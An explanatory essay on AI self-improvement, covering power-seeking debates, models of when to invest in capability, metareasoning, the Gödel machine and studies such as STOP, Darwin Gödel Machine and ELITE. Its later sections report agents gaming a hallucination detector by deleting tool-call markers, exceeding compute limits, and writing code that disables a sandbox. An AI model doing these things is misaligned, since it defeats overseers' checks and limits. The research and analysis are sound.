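The main dispute is whether any of this applies to a system whose goals came from training. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. A permutation swaps the two numbers. But he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values, even with different parents and a different upbringing. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. He thinks the same is true of an intelligent system trained in a reasonably good environment.

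Turner and colleagues partly accept this. They note that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they answer that it may still be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney gives a related reason to care about random goals. If agents have a tendency by default, developers may find it hard to be confident before deployment that training has removed it, though he is unsure how hard this will be. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that Gallow's sceptical result also assumes total ignorance about an AI's goals. Knowing more about those goals could make power-seeking seem more or less likely.

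Thorstad argues that modern systems would not misread their instructions so badly. As evidence, he reports asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is fairly weak evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task, because describing the right choice is easier than making it. It is even weaker evidence about self-improvement, because a system can understand why it shouldn't give people tumours and still have no moral objection to a faster search algorithm.

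Thorstad mainly argues against a much stronger claim than the one discussed here. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it. An agent could improve itself in modest ways without the ruthlessness that the strongest claim requires. But the bank example also applies to self-improvement, because an agent that wants to respect its owner's instructions may turn down an upgrade that would help with its task.

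Trained systems are probably not much like random draws, then, but this doesn't clearly make self-improvement less attractive to them. Developers want agents that prove theorems, fix bugs or run businesses, and greater capability helps with such work more reliably than it helps with an arbitrary ranking of final states. But developers also give agents short tasks and limited permissions, which reduce the appeal of self-improvement. At the fork, an agent trained to want D improves itself first, while one trained to want A never does. The count of 18 to 6 doesn't help predict either result, which depends on the agent's goal and the resources the improvement would take.

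## How could the choice between working and self-improvement be modelled?

An agent deciding whether to improve itself needs to know how long the improvement takes, how much it raises output and how long the agent can use it afterwards. It can then use fairly simple models to work out how to divide its time between working and improving itself. The models below treat the agent's goal as fixed, although a change that raises capability might also alter the goal. Numbers in the worked examples are illustrative unless they come from a named work.

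### The resource balance principle

Omohundro's resource balance principle starts from a computing problem in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), in which two programs share a fixed amount of storage space. A program with more space can usually run faster, for example by storing answers it often needs instead of working them out again. At the extreme, the whole program becomes a table of answers. More space never slows a program down, but each extra unit tends to save less time than the one before. To run both programs as quickly as possible, one should shift space between them until an extra unit would save the same amount of time in either.

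Suppose two programs share 30 megabytes. With s megabytes, one takes 100/s seconds and the other takes 400/s. If each gets 15 megabytes, they take 33.3 seconds in total. An extra megabyte would then save four times as much time in the slower program, so that program should get more. The best split gives it 20 megabytes and the other 10, which reduces the total to 30 seconds.

The general principle is that each resource should be divided so that one more unit would add the same expected utility in any use. Omohundro applies this to learning time, to the effort a system spends on proving different theorems, and to the relative size of an animal's heart and lungs. Self-improvement draws on the same resources as work, so by this principle an agent should spend time on it until one more hour would add as much to the final result as one more hour of work.

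The principle works best when an agent can spend in small amounts and each extra amount brings a slightly smaller return. But a self-improvement often brings no benefit until it is complete. Suppose an agent has 100 hours, produces one unit an hour, and can spend 10 hours building a tool that raises its output by 20%. It then produces 90 × 1.2 = 108 units instead of 100. But nine hours of building produce only an unfinished tool. If the agent decided hour by hour, and built only when the next hour of building would itself raise total output, it would never start, so it has to compare whole plans.

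Like the theorem-proving agent's redesign, the tool is a bad investment when too little time remains. With T hours available, building it pays only if 1.2 × (T − 10) is greater than T, which means that T must be more than 60. For a tool that takes k hours and raises output by a fraction g, the condition is

T > k(1 + g)/g

If the tool took 5 hours instead of 10, the threshold would fall from 60 hours to 30. If it took 10 hours but raised output by only 10%, the threshold would rise to 110.

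### Investing first and working later

An agent that can keep improving itself has to decide when to stop. Let c be its capability, measured as output per hour and starting at 1. While the agent invests in itself, c grows at rate r·c per hour, so after t hours of investment c = e^(rt). While the agent works, it produces c units per hour and c stays constant.

All the investment should come before any of the work. If the agent ever worked for an hour and then invested for an hour, it could swap the two and do the same hour of work with greater capability. A plan therefore comes down to the hour t at which the agent switches to work, and its total output is

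(T − t) × e^(rt)

Suppose s hours remain. If the agent invests for a short time dt, its capability rises by r·c·dt, which adds r·c·s·dt to its output over the remaining s hours. It gives up the c·dt units it could have produced while investing. Investing is better as long as r·s is greater than 1, so the agent should switch to working when 1/r hours remain. If it has less than 1/r hours in total, it should never invest. The agent's capability c cancels out of the comparison, so a system that starts ten times as capable should switch at the same hour.

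With T = 100 and r = 0.05, 1/r is 20 hours and the agent switches at hour 80. By then its capability is about 54.6, and in the last 20 hours it produces about 1,092 units.

Most of that output comes from compounding. Suppose instead that each hour of investment adds the same 0.05 to capability, so that c = 1 + 0.05t. The agent should then switch at hour 40, when c is 3, and its output is 180. At that point, another hour of investment would add 0.05 units to the output of each of about 60 remaining hours, or three units in all. An hour of work also produces three units, so the resource balance principle holds exactly in this case.

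| Hours of investment | Output if gains compound | Output if gains don't compound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 217 | 160 |
| 40 | 443 | 180 |
| 60 | 803 | 160 |
| 80 | 1,092 | 100 |
| 90 | 900 | 55 |

In both cases, the system should keep improving itself as long as its capability grows by a larger fraction per hour than 1 divided by the hours remaining. The growth rate stays at 5% if gains compound, but otherwise falls from 5% to about 1.7% by hour 40, because the same hourly gain of 0.05 is a smaller share of a larger total.

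An agent that overestimates r can invest for so long that it gains nothing. Suppose it believes that r is 0.05 and invests for 80 hours, but the true rate is 0.02. It produces about 99 units, slightly fewer than if it had never invested, while switching to work at hour 50 would have produced 136. Underestimating r also reduces output. If r is 0.05, an agent that invests for only 50 hours produces 609 units instead of 1,092. An agent can limit such mistakes by measuring its progress, since after ten hours its capability should be about 1.65 if r is 0.05 but only 1.22 if r is 0.02. The value of r for real AI systems is an empirical question.

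The economist Yoram Ben-Porath published a similar model of human training in 1967. People in his model divide their time between earning and acquiring skills, and they train most when young because they have more working years left to use what they learn. They shift from training to earning more gradually than in the model here, because additional training within a year brings diminishing returns.

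### What happens without a deadline

If the agent can work forever, it needs some way to compare early output with late output. Let ρ be its discount rate per hour. An agent that invests until hour t and then works forever gets a total discounted value of

e^((r − ρ)t)/ρ

If r is below ρ, this value falls as t increases, so the agent should start work at once. If r is above ρ, the value rises without limit. With r = 0.05 and ρ = 0.02, starting work immediately is worth 50 units, starting at hour 100 is worth about 1,004, and starting at hour 200 is worth about 20,170.

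Whatever starting time the agent picks, a later one is better, so no best plan exists. An agent that always chooses the better of "start now" and "start an hour from now" will postpone its work forever and produce nothing, which is the worst possible result. It could commit to starting at hour 200, but the model gives no reason to choose that hour over hour 201.

A constant chance that someone will permanently shut the agent down can restore a best plan, because it has the same effect as a discount rate and the two add together. If their sum is greater than r, the agent should start working immediately. The agent also stops postponing work if its gains don't compound. For example, with c = 1 + 0.05t and ρ = 0.02, it should spend 30 hours improving itself and then work.

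The problem therefore arises only if compounding never slows. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether any level of capability lets a program improve itself without limit. He reports that decades of attempts produced learning programs, including EURISKO, that improved for a while and then "ran out of steam". One explanation he considers is that every learning system needs built-in assumptions, and that stronger assumptions make it learn faster but restrict what it can learn.

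Hall nevertheless concludes that unlimited improvement is possible, mainly because the scientific community seems to have achieved it. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but the community has replaced its assumptions many times. He thinks self-improvement could continue without limit only once there was a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. But science also grew because more people joined it and societies spent more on it, so its history doesn't show how long a fixed group with fixed resources could keep improving.

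If capability has a ceiling, an agent may need to invest much less in self-improvement. Suppose capability grows by 5% with each hour of self-improvement but can't exceed 3. With 100 hours available, the agent reaches the ceiling after about 22 hours, then starts work and produces about 230 units.

### The value of thinking before acting

A closely related choice is how long a program should think before it acts. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) is a standard source on this subject. Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning. The value of a computation is the expected utility of acting after it, minus the expected utility of acting now, minus the utility lost by the delay.

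For example, an agent may have time for only one of two bug fixes. Fix A is worth 10 units. Fix B is worth either 4 or 12, with equal probability, and a short analysis would reveal which. Without the analysis, the agent chooses A and gets 10. With it, the agent gets 12 half the time and 10 otherwise, an average of 11. The analysis is worth doing if it takes less than one unit's worth of time. If B were worth either 7 or 9, the analysis would be useless, because the agent would choose A anyway. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes part of Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, lists the same two reasons not to compute: the time is worth more than the gain, or the result can't change the choice.

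Self-improvement differs from this kind of analysis because it can affect many later decisions. An analysis that gains 0.1 units and uses resources worth 5 units isn't worth doing for one bug. If developing a better method of analysis uses the same resources once and gains 0.1 units on each bug, it is worth doing if the agent will use the method on more than 50 bugs.

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* applies the value of computation to decisions in medicine, where delay can harm the patient. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, give a numerical example. In their model, t seconds of computation produce an answer worth 1 − e^(−kt), which approaches 1 as the answer improves, and each second of delay reduces the net value by c (which here does not mean capability). With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the program should compute for 9.16 seconds,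 for a net value of 0.23. If c doubles to 0.08, it should compute for only 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02. If c is 0.1 or more, it should act at once.

Horvitz and Breese then add planning that makes the rest of the computation faster. For a task with a fixed result, they minimise the total time spent on planning, carrying out the plan and working out how to divide the time. The program should stop planning when another second of planning would save exactly one second of execution. If a task takes 100 seconds without planning and 100/(1 + p) seconds after p seconds of planning, the program should plan for nine seconds and then execute for ten.

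In another of their models, planning for time p raises the program's speed to K(p), and the quality of the answer depends on both speed and execution time. If it depends equally strongly on the two, the best execution time is

K(p)/K′(p)

where K′ is the rate at which further planning raises speed. This is the switching rule from the invest-then-work model. If speed compounds at rate r, the formula gives 1/r. If speed is 1 + 0.05p and 100 hours are available, it gives 40 hours of planning and 60 of execution. Horvitz and Breese had a single problem in mind, not a lasting change to the system, but the mathematics is the same.

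### Deciding how long to decide

Making these calculations also takes time. The agent that could build a tool in 10 hours stood to gain 8 units, but spending 6 hours and 40 minutes working out whether to build it would cancel that gain. First estimating how much analysis the decision deserves leads to the regress problem in metareasoning, because that estimate would take time too, as would deciding how carefully to make it.

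Omohundro says the regress "bottoms out" because acting eventually has higher expected utility than more thinking. Such a point exists whenever time is valuable and further thinking has diminishing returns. But the agent has to recognise that it has reached this point, which may take another calculation. In practice, the agent has to stop at some level without having checked that stopping there is best.

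Horvitz and Breese avoid most of the problem by solving the equations in advance. The program then puts a few numbers into the resulting formula. This takes a small, constant time, a hundredth of a second in their numerical example, which they include in the total. The method works if the agent knows roughly how planning time affects speed, as it may for a familiar type of problem. An agent considering an entirely new design for itself has no such formula.

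Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, judge the agent by a different standard. They argue that no real system can be perfectly rational. They call an agent "bounded-optimal" if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment. Such a program may stop thinking after a fixed number of seconds, without calculating whether that is the right number, if every more careful program would do worse on that machine. The designer then has to make the difficult comparison. But a self-improving agent is partly its own designer, so it still faces some of that difficulty.

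### The Gödel machine

When Schmidhuber's Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself, it also decides to stop looking for something better. The design, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), starts with a program in two parts. One part acts in the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs that some rewrite of the program would be useful. Both run on the same hardware, so they have to share its time.

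The machine reasons from axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about the environment, the resources that computing and acting use, and its utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. The machine also accounts for the resources its proof search uses.

The search produces pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof. The machine makes a rewrite only if it has proved that

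expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of continuing unchanged

A machine that continues unchanged also continues to search. The inequality therefore compares the candidate rewrite with everything the machine might find later, allowing for the time needed to find it. If it were better to wait for another rewrite, the inequality would be false, and a machine with sound axioms could not prove it. For this reason Schmidhuber calls each rewrite "globally optimal".

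The machine also has no separate level for thinking about how to think, since a rewrite can change the proof search itself. If a new search procedure makes later improvements easier or harder to find, the machine must include that effect when it compares the two utilities. Each proof applies to a rewrite at a particular time, and the machine checks that it can still make the rewrite by then.

Some of these proofs may be short, because the machine only has to show which utility is greater, not calculate either exactly. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes a negligible part of the machine's life to install. In another example, the machine earns the most reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial program begins with a long set-up phase. With suitable axioms, it can quickly prove that it should interrupt the set-up and start pressing.

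Schmidhuber compares the Gödel machine with an earlier algorithm by Marcus Hutter, which runs the best program found so far while searching for a proof that another is faster. According to Omohundro, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the fastest possible program, once the problem is large enough. That guarantee excludes fixed delays, which can be enormous. A Gödel machine can also change its own proof search if it finds the necessary proof, which Hutter's algorithm can't do.

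Until it finds that proof, a Gödel machine can also be extremely slow. The version Schmidhuber describes tries many methods of finding proofs and gives each one time in proportion to a probability assigned at the start. If a useful method is 100 instructions long and each instruction is one of two possibilities, its probability is 1 in 2^100. The search is then guaranteed only to take no more than about 10^30 times as long as that method would need alone. Schmidhuber's guarantee still holds, because this factor doesn't increase with the difficulty of the proof, but no real agent could wait that long.

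The Gödel machine doesn't fully avoid the regress either. Its designers decide how much time the initial program spends searching for proofs, and the machine follows that division without proof that it is a good one. If the machine spent half of a 100-hour life searching and found nothing, it would produce 50 units instead of 100.

It must also ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful from its axioms, or can't prove within its limits of time and storage. This would probably rule out most of the changes that current self-improving agents make. Developers accept a retrained network because it scores well on tests, which is evidence of an improvement but not proof.

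### Improving during idle time

So far, every hour of self-improvement has been an hour lost to work. But an agent often has idle hours, and Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues (2013) propose a way to use them in *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*. They count energy, time and input as an agent's basic resources, and include input because an agent can't observe everything and has to choose what to pay attention to. They also insist on measuring time by a clock outside the machine, since a deadline doesn't move when the machine runs slowly.

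They distinguish finding a better way to do a task from doing the same thing faster. Their example is a person who can tie a proper shoelace knot in ten seconds after one explanation. Getting down to three seconds takes practice but no further knowledge. A computer program can make a similar gain through compilation, which translates its code into instructions the processor can run directly.

If an hour of practice cuts the time to tie a knot from ten seconds to three, it will have saved more time than it took after 515 knots. Steunebrink and colleagues recommend re-encoding only skills that have already proved useful and reliable, because the process can use a lot of resources and may leave the agent with a component it can no longer inspect. An agent that follows this rule will start some improvements later than it would under the invest-then-work model, because it has to use a skill for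 a while before it knows whether the skill is worth speeding up. But it avoids spending hours on skills it will never need again.

Their framework divides the agent's activity into three processes, Work, Play and Dream. In Work, the agent pursues the goals its user has set and spends no time exploring. In Play, it has no goals left or doesn't know how to reach them, so it explores under supervision. In Dream, it is cut off from its surroundings, perhaps because its supervisor has gone to bed, and it processes stored experiences and compresses or compiles what it has learned.

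If an agent builds its ten-hour tool overnight, when it has nothing else to do, it can still work for the full 100 hours and produce 120 units. The 60-hour threshold no longer applies, and the tool is worthwhile if it saves more energy and computing time than building it used. The paper gives no formula for scheduling the three processes. Building tools in idle time helps less when many users share a system, because some users may be busy while others are not, and the system's owner can often sell the spare computing time.

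### Buying an improvement instead of making it

An agent that can earn money could also keep working and pay someone else for the improvement. If it could earn the price of the tool in five hours, it would have 95 hours left to use the tool and would produce 114 units, compared with 108 if it built the tool itself. A seller can often charge a low price because it spreads the cost of developing the tool across many customers.

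The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, an essay based on a paper from the AGI-08 conference, argues that a single human-level AI would always do better to buy improvements than to develop them itself. It estimates that about 30,000 people in the United States work in fields related to cognitive science, and assumes that together they improve AI as fast as computer chips improve under Moore's law. One AI with the ability of one researcher would then improve itself by about 0.002% a year. It would gain far more by working as an accountant and spending part of its salary on new hardware.

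According to the essay, an AI that plans to start improving itself once it has bought enough hardware to match the rest of the industry will have to keep waiting, because the industry is also using AI and advancing at the same rate. For example, the AI may get better at designing chips, but so will Intel. The essay's estimates could be off, but its conclusion still holds if as few as 300 researchers could produce the same progress.

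The argument depends on the AI working alone. The essay also describes a case in which 30,000 AI researchers take over the whole field's work, running on hardware that gets cheaper while they improve their own software. After a decade they would do the work of about 5 billion people, a rate the essay presents as an upper limit. Copies also make small improvements more worthwhile. If ten copies of an agent split the ten hours of work on a tool and then all use it, each copy works on it for one hour. The tool then saves more time than it takes to build if each copy has more than six hours available, compared with 60 hours for a single agent.

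One of the essay's reasons for caution is now weaker. It argued that if AI were especially good at programming, human programmers would already have assistants that made them drastically faster. Hall similarly expected early human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Language models have since become widely used programming assistants, and Anthropic reported that Claude wrote most of the code the company merged. An AI may therefore be better at improving software than the essay assumed. But its competitors can use the same models, so this alone doesn't make developing an improvement cheaper than buying one.

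The choice probably depends most on how specialised the improvement is. Faster chips and general-purpose models are useful to millions of customers, and a single agent could hardly make them more cheaply than it could buy them. A script that reproduces errors in one company's billing software has no such market, so the bug-fixing agent would have to write it itself. Whether it should do so depends on how many of those errors it still has to fix.

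## What changes when greater capability is itself the objective?

The bug-fixing agent should write its error-reproducing script only if enough errors remain for the script to save more work than it takes to write. If the company instead asks the agent to become as good at fixing bugs as it can by Friday, the length of the backlog doesn't affect that decision, because fixing bugs doesn't count toward the new assignment.

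### The same model without the work

In the invest-then-work model, an agent with T hours invests until hour t and then produces (T − t) × e^(rt) units. If the objective is capability at the deadline, the first factor disappears and the payoff is just

e^(rt)

Final capability rises with the hours invested, t, for any positive growth rate r, so the best plan is to invest for all T hours. With T = 100 and r = 0.05, an agent that maximizes output stops investing at hour 80, when its capability is 54.6. An agent that maximizes capability continues to hour 100 and reaches 148.4, but produces no output.

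When capability is itself the objective, the agent's plan no longer depends on whether gains compound. If each hour of self-improvement adds a flat 0.05, an agent whose objective is output stops improving itself at hour 40, but one whose objective is capability continues to hour 100, when its capability is 6. An hour of ordinary work adds nothing to capability unless the agent learns from it, so by the resource balance principle even a tiny improvement is a better use of the hour. When output was the objective, the ten-hour tool that raises output by 20% was worth building only if more than 60 hours remained. Now it is worth building with ten hours left, even though there will be no time to use it.

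The agent has no more reason to invest once its capability reaches a ceiling and the returns fall to zero. But an agent unsure whether it has reached the ceiling still has a reason to keep trying, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

Without a deadline, an agent whose objective is output can keep improving itself and never start the work, which is the worst possible result for that objective. An agent whose objective is capability can also keep improving itself forever, but this is exactly what its objective requires. People can write a stopping point into an objective, such as "fix 60 of these 100 bugs, then stop". The objective "become as capable as possible" has no stopping point, so any limit has to come from the budget, restrictions on the agent's actions, or someone who can end the run.

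### The score is not the capability

A program can't measure its own capability directly, so it optimizes a numerical proxy instead, such as the share of 60 test bugs that it fixes.

The score can rise for reasons that have little to do with capability. A change may help only with those 60 bugs, or it may exploit a mistake in the scoring program. It may also make the agent use three times as much computation on each bug, which improves the results but not what the agent can do with a given amount of computation.

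A high score can also come from luck. Suppose 80 agents each have a 50% chance of fixing any given bug. On a test of 60 bugs, the top scorer will typically fix about 65%, although all the agents are equally good. Retesting the winner on new bugs corrects this error, but it doesn't help if the scoring program is at fault.

### STOP

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes an early language-model system of this kind. STOP starts with a short program called an improver. Given some code and a way to score it, the improver prompts a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers rated an improver by the average score of the code it had improved. They then gave the improver its own source code to improve, using that rating as the score, and repeated this for a fixed number of rounds.

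The main test task was learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits, labeled by whether an unknown subset of the bits contains an odd number of 1s. Some of the labels are wrong, and the code must predict the right labels for new strings. With GPT-4, the original improver scored about 61%, and the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds. One improved version also beat the original on five other tasks without further changes. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, the score rose from 21% to 75%, but on a problem of assigning facilities to locations it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

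With weaker models, the same loop lowered the average score. Only 12% of the runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more. That model sometimes proposed strategies, such as randomly replacing text in a few lines, that did little harm to a short solution but damaged the improver. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can become better at the tasks without becoming better at improving itself. This is the difference between ordinary and recursive self-improvement. STOP's rating measures that difference only indirectly.

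STOP also produced an "accuracy" of over 1000%. The scoring code divided the number of correct predictions by the number of questions, and one change returned the predictions in an array of the wrong shape. A score of 1000% is obviously an error, but if the same kind of mistake had turned 60% into 70%, the researchers might well have reported it as progress.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before it changes anything. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system begins with one simple coding agent, which has a command line, a basic file editor and a language model that stays the same. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and a second model reads the logs of that agent's failures and proposes one change. The agent then edits its own code to make the change. The new version joins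 the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

An agent's chance of being picked is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is its score, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of working versions that already descend directly from it. An agent that scores 50% and has nine such descendants gets a weight of 0.05. An untried agent that scores only 20% gets almost the same weight, 0.047. The rule therefore spends some of the budget on agents that look poor, and this seems to have been useful, since the line that led to the best agent twice passed through a version that scored lower than its parent.

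Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and the score rose from 20% to 50%. Among other changes, the agents modified their editor so it could replace part of a file instead of only overwriting the whole file. They also added retries for attempts that changed no source code. Some of these changes use more computation per task. Zhang and colleagues report that the better agents cost more to run than the original, though the most expensive agents weren't always the best. So part of the 30-point gain came from using more resources.

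In one comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, so no agent modified itself. The best score was 39%, and progress tapered off quickly. On these figures, 19 of the 30 points the full system gained didn't require agents to become better at modifying agents, and the other 11 may have. Some more direct evidence of recursive improvement is that about 51% of the versions made by the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made them. In a second comparison run, the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, and the best score was 23%.

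The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the full run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while each comparison run cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues describe three repeat runs, all on Polyglot, a much cheaper benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. They leave open whether a longer run would bring further improvement.

Most of the money probably went on testing. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and roughly 40 of the 80 versions reached that test, for a total of about $14,000. The owner still needs the run to earn back its cost, although the search does not take this into account. If each additional solved problem were worth $5 to a company, an agent that solves 30 more in every hundred would have to attempt about 14,700 problems to earn back $22,000, even ignoring its higher running cost.

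A good part of the higher score reflected a real gain in capability, but the score on the search tasks was a poor guide to how much. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the score rose by 24 points, from 14% to 38%. On the full benchmark it rose by 16.5 points, from 14.2% to 30.7%, nearly a third less. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, but the agent developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. Changing the language model also gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% against the original's 19%, while the Polyglot agent scored 36.8% against the original's 35.6%.

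A smaller experiment produced a clear case of gaming. The model inside the agent sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its results instead of running the tool, and the researchers set the search to reduce this. The agent's program recorded special markers whenever a tool really ran, so the scoring code detected imaginary calls by looking for those markers in the model's own text. One version reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade changing them. The imaginary calls continued, but the scoring code could no longer detect them. Another version actually reduced the problem but scored only 1.67, so choosing by score alone would have favored the version that gamed the test.

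The researchers had already hidden the checking code from the agents. They found that this kind of gaming happened more often when the code was visible, so hiding a test seems worthwhile, but it didn't prevent the gaming in a search of 150 rounds.

### Self-improvement without a test score

If selecting on a score encourages gaming, one response is to leave the score out of the loop. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ELITE that does this. In each generation, a language model reads the agent's code, looks for limitations and proposes seven improvements. It implements each one separately, starting from the same parent agent. Automatic checks reject versions that don't run or that break basic rules. The model then reads the remaining versions, decides which of their mechanisms would work together, and writes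 one new agent that combines them. In one generation, for example, it combined one version's ability to report failed commands with another's ability to read very long outputs.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly on how well its descendants perform. All three started from the same agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two older methods selected agents by their results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The researchers tested the final agents on two other sets of tasks. The scores are averages over three runs, but the hours and fees for the two older methods come from their first runs only.

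| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 | $8 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained almost 27 points on the tasks it used for selection and lost about one point on each of the others. I. J. Good's machine that designs better machines would need gains that extend much further, since a gain limited to 60 tasks is of little use for designing anything. The contrast was less sharp with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and none on Polyglot with that model, though this was a single run.

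A variant of ELITE provides a more controlled comparison. Like ELITE, it made seven versions in each generation, but it kept whichever scored best on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, higher than ELITE's score, but only 70% and 62% on the other two benchmarks. One would expect this if selecting on a score partly improves the agent and partly fits it to the test. However, the researchers ran the variant only once and the test sets are small, so a three-point difference may mean little.

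ELITE still depends on a proxy, the language model's judgment of what makes good code, and that judgment can be wrong. In the first generation that produced an accepted agent, six of the seven separate versions scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh scored 3.3%. Without the automatic checks, the final agents averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro and did worse than the starting agent on all three benchmarks.

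In the run that Ren and colleagues followed most closely, the gains levelled off early. The first accepted update raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60% to 81.7%. The next four together added only 5 points, and the score fell twice along the way. Almost any one of the first seven changes would have brought most of the gain, so the starting agent probably had an obvious weakness that was easy to fix. The test also left little room for further gains, since the agent solved 52 of the 60 tasks by the end.

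By contrast, in a run that started with a better agent, using Claude Opus 5.5 and an established open-source scaffold, the first accepted update added less than 2 points to a score of 71.7%. The score reached 80% after the third update and 83.3% after the sixth. Neither run lasted longer than ten generations, so it's unclear from them whether such gains would continue for long.

The language model seems to matter at least as much as the search. Ren and colleagues began with the same simple scaffold as the Darwin Gödel Machine. With a 2026 model, that scaffold solved 64% of their SWE-bench Verified tasks before any self-improvement. In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine's search cost about $22,000 and reached 50% on a different selection of tasks from that benchmark. An owner who had waited for a better model would have got the larger improvement without paying for the search.

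### Who sets the budget

In all three of the main systems described here, the researchers set the objective and decided how long the search would run.

| | STOP | Darwin Gödel Machine | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Produce better code on test tasks | Raise a benchmark score | Repair the agent's limitations |
| What it may change | The improver's code | The coding agent's code | The coding agent's code |
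| Budget | Fixed rounds and a limit on model calls | 80 rounds, with time limits | Ten generations of up to seven versions |
| Control over its own share | None intended, but some versions exceeded the limits | None over the number of rounds or the choice of agents | None over the number of generations |

STOP is the exception. It limited how often an improver could call the language model and the scoring function, but at first it didn't strictly enforce the limits. Most of the early programs stayed within them, but programs that exceeded them scored better, so the search selected those. Some revisions removed the written limits for "simplification", and at least one proposed program tried to create a new connection to the language model with a larger allowance. Nobody had given STOP the objective of getting more computation, but more computation raised the score, and a search that keeps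 whatever raises the score will favor programs that get more computation if it can find them.

The same researchers also tested whether GPT-4 would remove a sandbox, a restriction on what the code could do when it ran. They had the model write 10,000 separate improvements and looked for code that switched off or bypassed the restriction. They found such code in 0.42% of GPT-4's improvements and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. A written warning did not reduce the rate. Efficiency was usually the reason given in the accompanying comments, and the researchers do not infer intent. At a rate of 0.42%, a search that makes 1,000 attempts would produce about four such programs and would keep them if they scored well.

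ELITE's checks show the value of enforcing a limit. They rejected one new agent for exceeding a limit on calls, and the search continued from the old agent. Enforcement can't cover everything, though. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the number of rounds, but it gave itself three attempts at every task, which increased the computation used on each.

In some newer designs, the agent can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two such systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent. Zhang and colleagues kept this part of their own system fixed because they had a limited budget, and they estimate that evolving it could take exponentially more computation. An agent that can edit this procedure might change how many proposals it makes or how carefully it tests them. It would then be deciding how to allocate resources, but only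 within a total that someone else still pays for.

Safety can also suffer when it isn't part of the score. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents, which ran in isolation and under monitoring. But they warn that if a benchmark doesn't measure safety, selection could amplify a small problem over many generations. The removed markers are a mild example, because the change made the agent harder to monitor and the score still went up.

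### When is a change worth keeping?

A search that changes an agent in response to its failures can easily break something that used to work. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* ("harness" is another word for scaffold), by Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), works out when such a change is safe to adopt. They give each result a reward between 0 and 1 and ask whether the average reward over all the users' tasks will rise.

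Let Z be the agent's present failure rate, and let L be the amount that a change adds to the average reward through tasks the agent now fails. On tasks that it now does well, let δ be the largest average change in reward, up or down, that the rule allows. In the worst case all of that change is a loss, so the overall gain is at least

L − (1 − Z)δ

Suppose the agent fails 40% of its tasks, a change adds 0.05 to the average reward by improving results on those tasks, and δ is 0.05. Losses on the other 60% of tasks can lower the average by at most 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the average reward rises by at least 0.02.

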